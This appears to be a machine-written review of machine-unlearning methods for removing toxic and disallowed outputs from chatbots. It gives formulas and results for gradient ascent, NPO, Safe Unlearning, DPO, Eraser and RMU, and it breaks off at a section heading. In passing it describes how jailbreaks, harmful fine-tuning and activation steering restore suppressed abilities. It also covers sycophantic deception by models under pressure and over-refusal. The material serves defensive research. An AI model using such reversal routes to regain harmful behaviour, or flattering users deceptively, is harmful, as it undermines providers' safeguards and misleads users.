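# Unlearning toxic completions and disallowed behaviour in chatbots and commercial language model APIs

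## What it means for a chatbot to unlearn a behaviour

Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose something it has learned, without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists first wanted it for privacy, because when a person asks a company to erase their data, a model trained on those data may still carry traces of them. Safety researchers now want to use it to remove a chatbot's ability to write abuse or help with things its provider forbids, whereas ordinary safety training only teaches the chatbot to decline. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unresolved whether current methods remove anything from a model or only keep it from showing under normal use.

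### How a chatbot is made

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a system into stages. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, polite or vile, in the manner of the texts it was trained on.

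Most toxic text and harmful know-how enter at this point because the web contains both. Developers try to keep some of it out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document that accompanies the model, describes filtering training data and using safety classifiers (models that sort text) to prevent or reduce the use of harmful material. But *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) considers precise filtering impractical at the scale of pretraining. Complete filtering might not even be desirable, since a model trained on text with no insults would be a poor assistant to a forum moderator.

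Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they reward the kinds of answer that people prefer; the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of declining. The developer then connects the model to a chat interface, filters and other software, and offers the combined system through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs send prompts and receive answers.

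Customers can sometimes train a provider's model further on their own data through a fine-tuning API, without receiving the model's weights. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) describe the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads a file and the provider runs a light second pass of training, typically on a small add-on set of weights. The provider does not repeat the expensive preference training, so it implicitly assumes that the model's refusals will survive whatever was in the file. The file gives harmful text a second way into the model's training, and even harmless text in it can weaken the refusals.

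OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining active customers after 6 January 2027, but models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft has instead offered its current customers more time to fine-tune some of the same models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on its Foundry blog by an employee writing as davevoutila (2026).

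### Toxic style and forbidden help

A toxic completion is a continuation that is insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene, whether or not the user asked for it. For example, a user types "My neighbour borrowed my ladder again" and the model continues "because he is a worthless idiot". Disallowed behaviour is output that the provider's rules forbid, such as workable instructions for forging a resident's parking permit, even if given in a courteous tone. Many outputs are both toxic and disallowed. Each provider decides what to disallow. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI tests the model against its own list of "disallowed content" categories, and another company may forbid different things.

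The remark about the ladder contains no information worth hiding, so the developer wants to change the model's style, specifically its tendency to slip into contempt. Forging a permit also takes know-how, such as what a genuine permit looks like and how to print one, and a print shop needs much of the same know-how for honest work. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask whether a chatbot that must forget how to help build a bomb should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. That is a policy choice. Either choice may fail, because a model can recombine harmless knowledge it kept into the ability it was supposed to lose, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025).

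There is some evidence that the difference between style and knowledge also exists inside models. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to unlearn both in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A training objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. An objective they built for toxicity, which acts at several depths of the network at once, reduced it by 6–24%. Their explanation is that models retrieve facts through fairly structured steps, whereas toxicity is spread across the layers and takes different forms at different depths. The models were small and a single automatic classifier scored the toxicity, so these results are only suggestive.

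Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even after the researchers had disabled the models' refusals. Weights identified from malware examples alone also mattered for hate speech and instructions to cause physical harm, so these quite different harms depend partly on the same weights.

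The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Orgad and colleagues studied hate speech that a model writes on request, while Atil and colleagues measured how abusively a model continues a provocative passage when nobody has requested abuse. The ability to comply with a harmful request appears to be partly separate from the knowledge used to answer it, and pruning damaged that ability but left the knowledge in place. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers.

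### Forgetting, suppressing and never having known

In safety work, unlearning means further training meant to remove a chosen behaviour or body of knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. The forget set contains examples of what the model should stop producing, such as abusive sentences. The retain set contains ordinary examples, which developers train on at the same time to preserve useful abilities. Atil and colleagues used Wikipedia text for this set. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the general method, which combines one training objective for the forget set with another for the retain set and uses a number to set the balance between them.

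Unlearning for privacy has a much stricter standard. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine learning researchers often read it as applying to models trained on those data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed. Under this reading, the forget set F is an exact subset of the training data D, and the retain set is everything else, D \ F. The goal is to obtain exactly the model that the same training procedure would have produced from D \ F alone.

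Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares distributions of models, not single ones. Exact unlearning requires that

distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D \ F),

and approximate unlearning allows the two to differ by no more than a stated tolerance, on some stated measure of distance. Retraining from scratch would meet the standard by construction. For a modern language model that is usually too expensive, as Xu, Du and colleagues explain in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, and most researchers therefore look for approximations.

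Under this definition, the unlearned model may answer any question that the retrained model would still answer, even if the answer is objectionable. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number. A model retrained without any document that contains the number may still produce it from what the model has learned about telephone numbers in general. Deleting the documents would be enough for privacy, but not for a safety team that wanted the number never to appear.

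A safety team also could not easily specify F, because nobody can list the documents from which a model learned to express contempt, or separate them from the novels and court reports that quote it. Lee and colleagues therefore treat both sets as curated examples of unwanted and wanted abilities, which need not have been in the training data. A chatbot that has unlearned abuse should also still be able to recognise it, which a model that had never seen any could hardly do.

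Yoon and colleagues conclude that "unlearning" should again mean only deletion, and that researchers should call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They have a point. When a benchmark shows only that a model stopped answering, calling the result unlearning claims more than the test measured. But the wider usage is now common in safety research, so the distinction has to be made with two narrower terms.

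Unlearning can suppress a behaviour, making it unlikely while leaving the model able to produce it, or remove that ability altogether. The practical way to identify removal is through relearning, the return of an unlearned behaviour after further fine-tuning. After removal, relearning should take about as much training as learning the behaviour from scratch. Shankar and colleagues add a middle level, at which training has weakened the knowledge inside the model but partial recovery remains possible.

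A model's answers alone cannot show whether a behaviour has been removed or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model of 100 million weights, trained on English and Korean, and a twin trained only on English. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it to imitate the English-only one until their outputs practically matched. They then trained both on Korean, and the bilingual model recovered the language far faster than its twin learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the twin. Korean is not hate speech and these models were tiny, but even near-perfect imitation of a model that had never learned Korean, the best case for suppression, left the bilingual model with most of its head start.

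Refusal training has a more limited goal than unlearning. It makes the model more likely to decline a harmful request but leaves it able to give the harmful answer. A jailbreak, which is a prompt built to elicit output the model was trained to withhold, exploits this remaining ability. Too much refusal training also causes over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Refusal training is poorly suited to toxic completions that nobody asked for, because there is no harmful request to decline.

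Filters are separate programs, often classifiers, that check the user's prompt or the model's answer and leave the model itself unchanged. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Yet according to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 where they do. Anyone who got past those classifiers would have access to the model's full ability. Bogen and colleagues doubt that "unlearning" is the right word for output suppression, whether developers retrain the model or add a filter.

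### Three kinds of access

*SoK* (2025), a review that sorts unlearning methods by their intended goal, suggests that data protection law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression at the output. Shankar and colleagues, however, regard true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence for hazardous knowledge, meaning that the model must be equivalent to one trained without the data. They differ because they have different adversaries in mind, and someone with the model on their own computer can do far more than someone typing into a chat window.

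**A user who can only send prompts** cannot change the model's weights. For a behaviour to stay suppressed against this user, the model would have to withhold it under every prompt that someone might find, including paraphrases, other languages and jailbreaks unlike anything in the forget set. No test covers every prompt, so researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer under a given attack. An accurate claim of suppression therefore names the attacks tested. The provider's filters also count towards suppression here, because the user interacts with the whole system and never with the model alone. Even removing information from the model is not a complete solution, because a user can paste the missing information into the prompt. The model can then work with it as if it had never forgotten it, an effect that Bogen and colleagues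 discuss under the name "ununlearning".

A customer who can fine-tune a model through an API can change its weights without seeing them, so a safety test of the original model does not cover the model the customer ends up using. A claim that a behaviour "stays suppressed" therefore has to hold after the customer's training. If the customer's data is innocent, such as a file of support tickets, ordinary training should not bring the behaviour back. Hossain and colleagues add a second requirement, that the customer's own task should still work normally. A hostile customer may mix harmful examples into the file, so a stricter test measures how many examples and how much training it takes to bring the behaviour back. A claim that the model resists such a customer is not very informative unless it states these amounts. The provider keeps some control, since it can inspect the file, test the finished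 model and keep filters around it.

An API customer who can retrain a model is hard to place in the usual security scheme, which divides adversaries into black-box (query access), grey-box (some knowledge of the system) and white-box (full access). Shankar and colleagues class relearning with small datasets as grey-box, which they define by what the adversary knows about the model, but this customer may know almost nothing about it.

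Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so whoever holds them can bypass the provider's filters and train the model without restriction. They can also intervene in the network directly. Shankar and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. The experimenters altered the model's internal activity without changing any weights, which raised its score on a test of that knowledge to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

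Suppression does little to stop such a person, who has time to undo it. Removal would help, but only by making the behaviour harder to restore, since anyone with enough data and computing power can teach it to a model that never had it. The sensible standard is therefore that relearning the behaviour should take about as much data and computing power as it would for a model that had never learned it. None of the methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed produced the equivalent of a model retrained without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, likewise judge that the evidence from model evaluations is not enough to establish that removal survives later updates.

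Reversing unlearning is also likely to take more effort for hazardous knowledge than for toxic language. To restore hazardous knowledge to a model that has truly lost it, an attacker must first find that knowledge elsewhere, and it may be scarce. Insults are easy to find, and any fluent model already has the vocabulary and grammar for them, so an attacker might need very little effort to restore a toxic style, even one that had been completely removed.

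## Training that lowers the probability of harmful responses

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The most direct way to unlearn an answer is to adjust the model's weights until p(y | x) is tiny. Refusal training can leave the rest of a harmful answer almost as likely as before once the model has begun to write it.

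### Early experiments with toxic text

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on its own writing, graded for toxicity. The model continues a large set of prompts, and Perspective API, a Google service that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is, grades the continuations. The training program sorts them into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and puts a different tag in front of the text in each group. The model trains on all five groups to learn what kind of writing follows each tag, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The cycle then repeats with new continuations. When the model is in use, its input always starts with the tag for the least toxic group.

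On 10,000 non-toxic test prompts, Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to 3.5%. Perspective API scored toxicity in both training and testing, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is, though human raters also tended to find the new text less toxic. Quark suppresses toxicity without removing it, because its training includes the most toxic fifth of the samples and so continues to train the model to produce such text when given the tag for the most toxic text.

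Subtraction can also reduce toxicity. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, deliberately fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which made 57% of its output toxic. They took the difference between the weights after and before this training and subtracted a multiple of it from the original model:

new weights = original weights − λ · (toxic weights − original weights)

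The number λ sets how much of the weight difference is subtracted. In a thousand samples, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. The method has been harder to apply to larger models. In tests on Llama-2-7B, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not remove toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge, because the weight difference also contained changes common to other kinds of fine-tuning. Subtracting only the part specific to toxicity worked better.

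### Gradient ascent

Training normally lowers a loss, which for a given answer is −log p(y | x), by moving the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces it. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way, so that the answer becomes less likely. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied it to harmful answers. Its attraction for them was that it needs only examples of bad answers, which user reports and deliberate testing supply cheaply. Preference training also needs good ones, often written by people. Their loss has three parts:

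loss = ε₁ · L(forget) + ε₂ · L(random) + ε₃ · L(normal)

L(forget) is log p(harmful answer | harmful prompt), so minimizing it is gradient ascent on the usual training loss. L(random) falls as the model becomes more likely to respond to a harmful prompt with the answer to an unrelated, ordinary question, which helps it keep writing grammatical sentences. L(normal) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model. The ε values set the balance between the three terms.

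The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection, and the ordinary questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Yao and colleagues gave three models 200 harmful prompts left out of the training, and a moderation model judged the replies.

| Model | Harmful replies before | After, without the random term | After, with all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
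| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

Most of the replies were blank space or nonsense, which a moderation model is unlikely to flag. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a developer with few resources should stop the harm first and work on helpful wording later. When they replaced the unrelated answers with a fixed refusal, OPT-1.3B produced readable text again and its harmful rate was still only 3%.

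The training took about 2% as long as a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback on the same model. The preference-trained model gave harmful replies to 7.5% of the unseen prompts, slightly more than the model unlearned without the random term, but its answers were varied and readable. The time saved therefore matters most to a developer who would accept no reply in place of a harmful one.

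Gradient ascent ruins a model when used without the other terms. Yao and colleagues ran it alone on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches of examples, the model still gave harmful replies, even though its loss on harmful answers had risen above 60. After about 1,000 batches it had stopped giving them, but by then it was also answering ordinary factual questions with nonsense.

Ilharco and colleagues had seen a similar result when they tried gradient ascent on GPT-2 Large. Toxic output fell to zero, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than random guessing would.

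The cause is how the gradient changes with a token's probability p. Ordinary training raises the score that determines p, with a gradient proportional to 1 − p, so the updates shrink as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers the score with a gradient that is also proportional to 1 − p, so the updates stay close to full strength as p approaches 0. The loss has no minimum at which training could settle, because log p can fall without limit. Large updates therefore continue after the token has become very unlikely, and they change weights that the model also uses for everything else.

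### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept the direction of gradient ascent and changed its strength. Let r be the current probability of the harmful answer divided by its probability before unlearning began, p₀(y | x). Their loss, averaged over the forget set, is

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), with r = p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As it shrinks, the loss shrinks towards zero and can go no lower. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight:

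weight = 2 · r^β / (1 + r^β)

The fraction r^β / (1 + r^β) starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. The values below are for β = 0.1.

| Harmful answer, compared with the start | r^β | Fraction | Weight (twice the fraction) | Weight in plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10⁵ times less likely | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 10¹⁰ times less likely | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1 |
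| 10²⁰ times less likely | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |

When an answer has become 10²⁰ times less likely, its gradient is about a fiftieth of what it would be under plain gradient ascent. Examples that the model has not yet unlearned keep most of their weight. If β is very close to zero, the weight stays near 1 throughout and the method reduces to gradient ascent.

Making a whole answer 10²⁰ times less likely makes each token only about 1.6 times less likely on average in a 100-token answer, and about 2% less likely in a 2,000-token answer. With a value of β that suits short answers, training may therefore stop lowering the probability of long ones too early. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) found the scale of this loss hard to set for models that write out long reasoning.

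Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization. Ten times as many steps move the weights ten times as far under ascent, but eventually add only a roughly fixed distance under negative preference optimization. Because the drift never quite ends, the method delays collapse for a very long time but does not rule it out.

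Their main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The researchers trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors, then trained it to forget a group of them, and compared it with a copy that had never learned about that group. When the group had two authors, ascent came closest to matching the comparison copy at the sixth training step and then rapidly got worse. The best step at which to stop varied between tasks without a clear pattern. When the group had twenty authors, only the new loss combined with a retain term achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's usefulness.

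Giving the retain term more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the retain set preserves the patterns of normal sentences while the forgetting term removes the particular facts. The unlearned model did give fluent answers with the wrong details, as if it had never read about the authors. This is a poor outcome for a harmful request, because the developer wants a clear refusal and negative preference optimization does not train the model to give one.

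### Safe Unlearning

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, focused on harmful answers because people can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, while the answers they are after look much alike. A model that learns only to recognise harmful requests has to recognise them in every disguise.

The first term of their loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer:

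L(harm) = −log σ(−β · log r)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant factor, this is negative preference optimization with its fading push. The second term is ordinary refusal training:

L(refuse) = −log p(refusal | harmful prompt)

When the researchers left this term out, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both replied to harmful requests with meaningless, repetitive fragments. To limit over-refusal, the third term trains on ordinary conversations:

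L(keep) = −log p(good answer | harmless prompt)

Omitting it cut Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that another model marks out of ten, from 6.78 to 3.23. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, slipped only from 67.4% to 66.3%. A developer who looked at exam results alone would have missed most of the damage. The complete loss is

loss = α · L(harm) + γ · L(refuse) + L(keep)

where α and γ set the balance. The data set was small, with 100 harmful requests, each paired with one harmful answer and one refusal, and 1,000 ordinary conversations. Training took about two hours on three graphics processors.

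How much the training changed token probabilities depended strongly on the request. In a reply to a harmful request that was not in the training data, the probability of a token in a stock opening like "Here are some ways" fell from 0.23 to about 10⁻¹¹. In a reply about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The researchers also wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on the same knowledge as the harmful answers, such as how a city's water supply works. Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Users would want this, but it also suggests that the training mostly cut the link between harmful requests and harmful answers and left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

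When the terms are added together, a change in the weights that helps one may undo progress on another. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, tracked how closely the forgetting and retaining gradients aligned while a small model unlearned TOFU authors, and found that the alignment rose and fell throughout training. Training software usually keeps one running average of recent gradients. DualOptim+ keeps a shared average plus separate corrections for forgetting and retaining, and it balanced the two better on several models.

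### When preference training acts as unlearning

Many developers already train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simple way to do so without a separate model to score the answers. With a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [log r(refusal) − log r(harmful)])

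where each r again compares the current probability with the starting one. Deleting the refusal from this formula leaves negative preference optimization, up to a constant, which is how Zhang, Lin and colleagues arrived at their method and its name.

The loss depends only on the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer. Training can widen this gap by making the refusal more likely, which is refusal training, or by making the harmful answer less likely, which is unlearning. The refusal's probability cannot exceed 1, so a very large gap must come mostly from lowering the probability of the harmful answer.

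The size of the gap depends on β. As in negative preference optimization, the push weakens as training succeeds, falling to about a fiftieth of its initial strength when the gap reaches a factor of 10^(2/β). That factor is 100 for β = 1, 10²⁰ for β = 0.1 and 10²⁰⁰ for β = 0.01. *GAW-PO* (2026) equivalently describes β as a penalty on departing from the original model, so a small β lets the model move much further from it.

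Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested both settings. They measured the perplexity of harmful answers to 100 requests that were not in the training data. A perplexity near 2 means each token of the harmful answer is easy for the model to predict, and a very high perplexity means the model would almost never write that answer.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 1.71 | 1.84 |
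| Refusal training | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Direct preference optimization, large β | 2.2 | 39.9 |
| Direct preference optimization, small β | 855,000 | 16,700,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 589,000 | 763,000 |

Refusal training left the probability of harmful answers almost unchanged. On Llama, direct preference optimization with a large β did little more. With a small β, it lowered that probability more than Safe Unlearning did, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. Whether preference training counts as unlearning therefore depends on β, which a developer may have chosen for other reasons, and the only way to find out is to measure the probability of harmful answers directly.

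However, these perplexities probably exaggerate the effect. The same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers used for training and for this measurement, so some of the increase may come from the trained model learning to avoid that phrasing. Harmful answers in a different style might remain more likely than the ones measured.

The fading push also matters in preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported that a version without it could make the model degenerate, a year before Zhang, Lin and colleagues explained the collapse of gradient ascent. The standard loss also has the weakness of treating every token of the rejected answer alike, although most tokens in a harmful answer are harmless words such as "the" and "then". *GAW-PO* gives each rejected token its own weight. This should suit unlearning, where pushing down harmless words is a likely source of collateral damage.

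### Choosing what to forget

All these losses need examples of bad answers, which a safe chatbot will not readily write and which are slow to collect by hand. In *Eraser*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore had a publicly available uncensored model answer 520 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The model they wanted to protect, Llama-2-7B-chat, did not have to write any such answers itself. They expected different answers to the same question to have a lot in common, so that unlearning the uncensored model's answer would also make Llama-2-7B-chat's own version less likely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built their forget set in a similar way and checked the answers by hand.

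Eraser uses gradient ascent but limits it:

loss = max(0, γ + L(forget)) + L(knowledge) + L(refuse)

L(forget) is the log-probability of the harmful answers, a negative number that falls during training. When it reaches −γ, the first term becomes zero and the ascent stops. Training continues on the other two terms, which gives the model time to recover its general ability and its refusals. The researchers set γ to 2 and found that general performance tended to decline at higher values. This limit is cruder than the weight in negative preference optimization because it applies to an average over the examples rather than to each one separately.

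Unlearning a whole harmful answer can damage what the model knows about the ordinary things mentioned in it, and L(knowledge) addresses this side effect. After plain gradient ascent on bomb-making answers, Llama 2 could no longer list specific uses of potassium nitrate, which also serves as a fertiliser and a food preservative. The original model had listed nine. To build a retain set from the forget set, Lu, Zeng and colleagues used another model to extract every such item from the harmful answers, then turned each into a harmless question. They trained the model to keep answering these questions as it had before.

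To test whether the harmful content of the forget set mattered, they also replaced the harmful answers with random strings of tokens and trained with gradient ascent alone. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, although the model had unlearned nothing harmful. Its general ability had declined, with its average score on seven standard tests falling from 63.6% to 61.7%. When they added Eraser's other terms, general ability recovered and the jailbreak's success rate rose to 19.0%. With real harmful answers, Eraser held that rate to 0.6% without reducing general ability. General damage can easily be mistaken for unlearning, so a gradient ascent result without such a control deserves little trust.

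Some behaviours are hard to capture in any list of answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that two sets of instructions for the same device share most of their steps, whereas two propaganda articles denying the same atrocity may share almost no arguments. Unlearning one article therefore does little to prevent the next. They also found their method weaker on subtle discrimination and hateful content, where the harm is often implicit. Both points suggest that toxic completions will be hard to remove, since a contemptuous remark can take even more forms than a propaganda article.

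Deception is a different problem because an answer is deceptive only if it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. A chatbot may state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then affirm the opposite because its instructions tell it to please the user. Unlearning the fact would make the problem worse. Each entry in Tang and Khanna's contrastive forget sets (September 2026) therefore contains one question, a neutral context, a context that puts pressure on the model, and the model's own answer in each context. For flattery, Tang and Khanna keep an entry only if the neutral answer is correct and the answer under pressure repeats the user's false claim. For other kinds of pressure, a second model judges whether the answer contradicts the neutral one.

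The forget set thus consists of one model's actual failures, and its size depends on how easily that model fails. Of 7,268 candidate entries for flattery, 17.6% qualified for one model with 32 billion weights and 36.5% for another. The researchers trained each model on 500 entries.

Negative preference optimization left much of the deception in place. It made the recorded false answer unlikely but did not train the model to give a different one, so the model tended to drop the false claim and keep the flattering tone. Training the model to give its neutral answer under pressure removed almost all the deception. But the neutral answer had been written without the context, and the model learned to ignore the context altogether. It stopped following harmless instructions from the company deploying it and revealed secrets it had been told to keep. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness,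 and ordinary tests of deception and ability did not detect it.

Their solution keeps the honest answer but adds a short passage before the model's reasoning, acknowledging the pressure and declining to give in to it. The retain set contains harmless tasks with the same kind of instructions, such as keeping to a format or playing a character. Deception on unseen questions fell from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, and the models still followed their other instructions. However, ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could bring back most of the deception.

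Tang and Khanna contrast deception with harmful behaviours that are unwanted in every context. Toxic language does not fit neatly into the second group, since a novelist may need an insult for a villain. A forget set made only of insults therefore risks teaching the model to avoid those words everywhere. Pairs of examples that use the same words, one acceptably and one abusively, would describe the unwanted behaviour more precisely.

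## Training that changes the model's internal representations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its hidden state or representation, which encodes what the network has computed so far about the token and its context. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

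The methods below include the model's hidden states in the loss. A hidden state is a vector, so training can target its length or its direction. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization also change hidden states, but only as a by-product of changing the probability of an answer.

### Why act inside the network

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that training on outputs teaches a model to enter an internal state that leads to a refusal. The states that lead to a harmful answer remain, and a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal to reach them. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the model needs much the same internal states to write it, so a developer who disrupts those states would not have to anticipate every prompt. Safe Unlearning relies on a similar assumption. A long answer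 also gives the defence many chances to work, since the model needs suitable states at every token.

Some evidence suggests that training a model on its outputs leaves the components that produce toxic text in place. Atil and colleagues cite an experiment in which direct preference optimization made a model less toxic but barely changed the vectors that promote toxic words. Many small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's activations away from those vectors.

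Changing a model's hidden states doesn't guarantee that its knowledge is removed either. That knowledge is stored in the weights, and training can scramble a hidden state at one layer while leaving most of the weights unchanged.

### RMU: a random target

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They choose one layer and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. The forgetting term is

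L(forget) = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h − c · u‖²

where h is the token's current hidden state at the chosen layer and c is a number that sets the length of the target. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The retain term keeps the hidden states of ordinary text close to h₀, their values in a frozen copy of the original model:

L(retain) = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

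The full loss is L(forget) + α · L(retain), where α sets the balance between the two terms. Training updates only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

All the tokens in a harmful passage get the same target. As their hidden states approach it, the differences between them shrink, leaving later layers with less information to use. Li, Pan and colleagues also found that lengthening the hidden-state vectors made them hard for later layers to process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* gives a theoretical explanation, in which steering lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens and so produces wrong or nonsensical answers. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this loss has a minimum, which it reaches when the hidden state equals c · u.

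The forget set consisted of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li, Pan and colleagues tested the result on WMDP, their set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They compared RMU with Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent method on Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot.

| Zephyr-7B | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU (general exam) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
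|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Yao and colleagues' method | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

Gradient ascent severely damaged the chatbot and still left most of the hazardous knowledge accessible. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) lowered its scores on hazardous-knowledge questions to near random guessing with little loss of general ability, and it worked about as well on two larger models.

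The average exam score hides damage to neighbouring subjects. RMU preserved performance in college biology and college computer science, but scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. The choice of retain set helps to explain this. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected harmless texts on the same subjects, but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because closely related material tended to make the model relearn what it was meant to forget. General Wikipedia text does little to train the model to separate ordinary virology from hazardous virology.

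Li, Pan and colleagues also used simple classifiers to try to read the answers directly from the hidden states, and these did only slightly better than guessing. But they acknowledge that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than unlearn it, since RMU changes only three layers.

According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can also make a model trained with RMU misbehave. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, and proposes adding random noise during training to weaken the effect. The problem could be serious for toxic language, because a moderator who asks whether a comment breaks the rules has to paste in the comment. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises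 RMU for pushing hidden states randomly, regardless of which features carry the hazardous knowledge, and proposes a more selective version.

### Circuit breakers: away from the original direction

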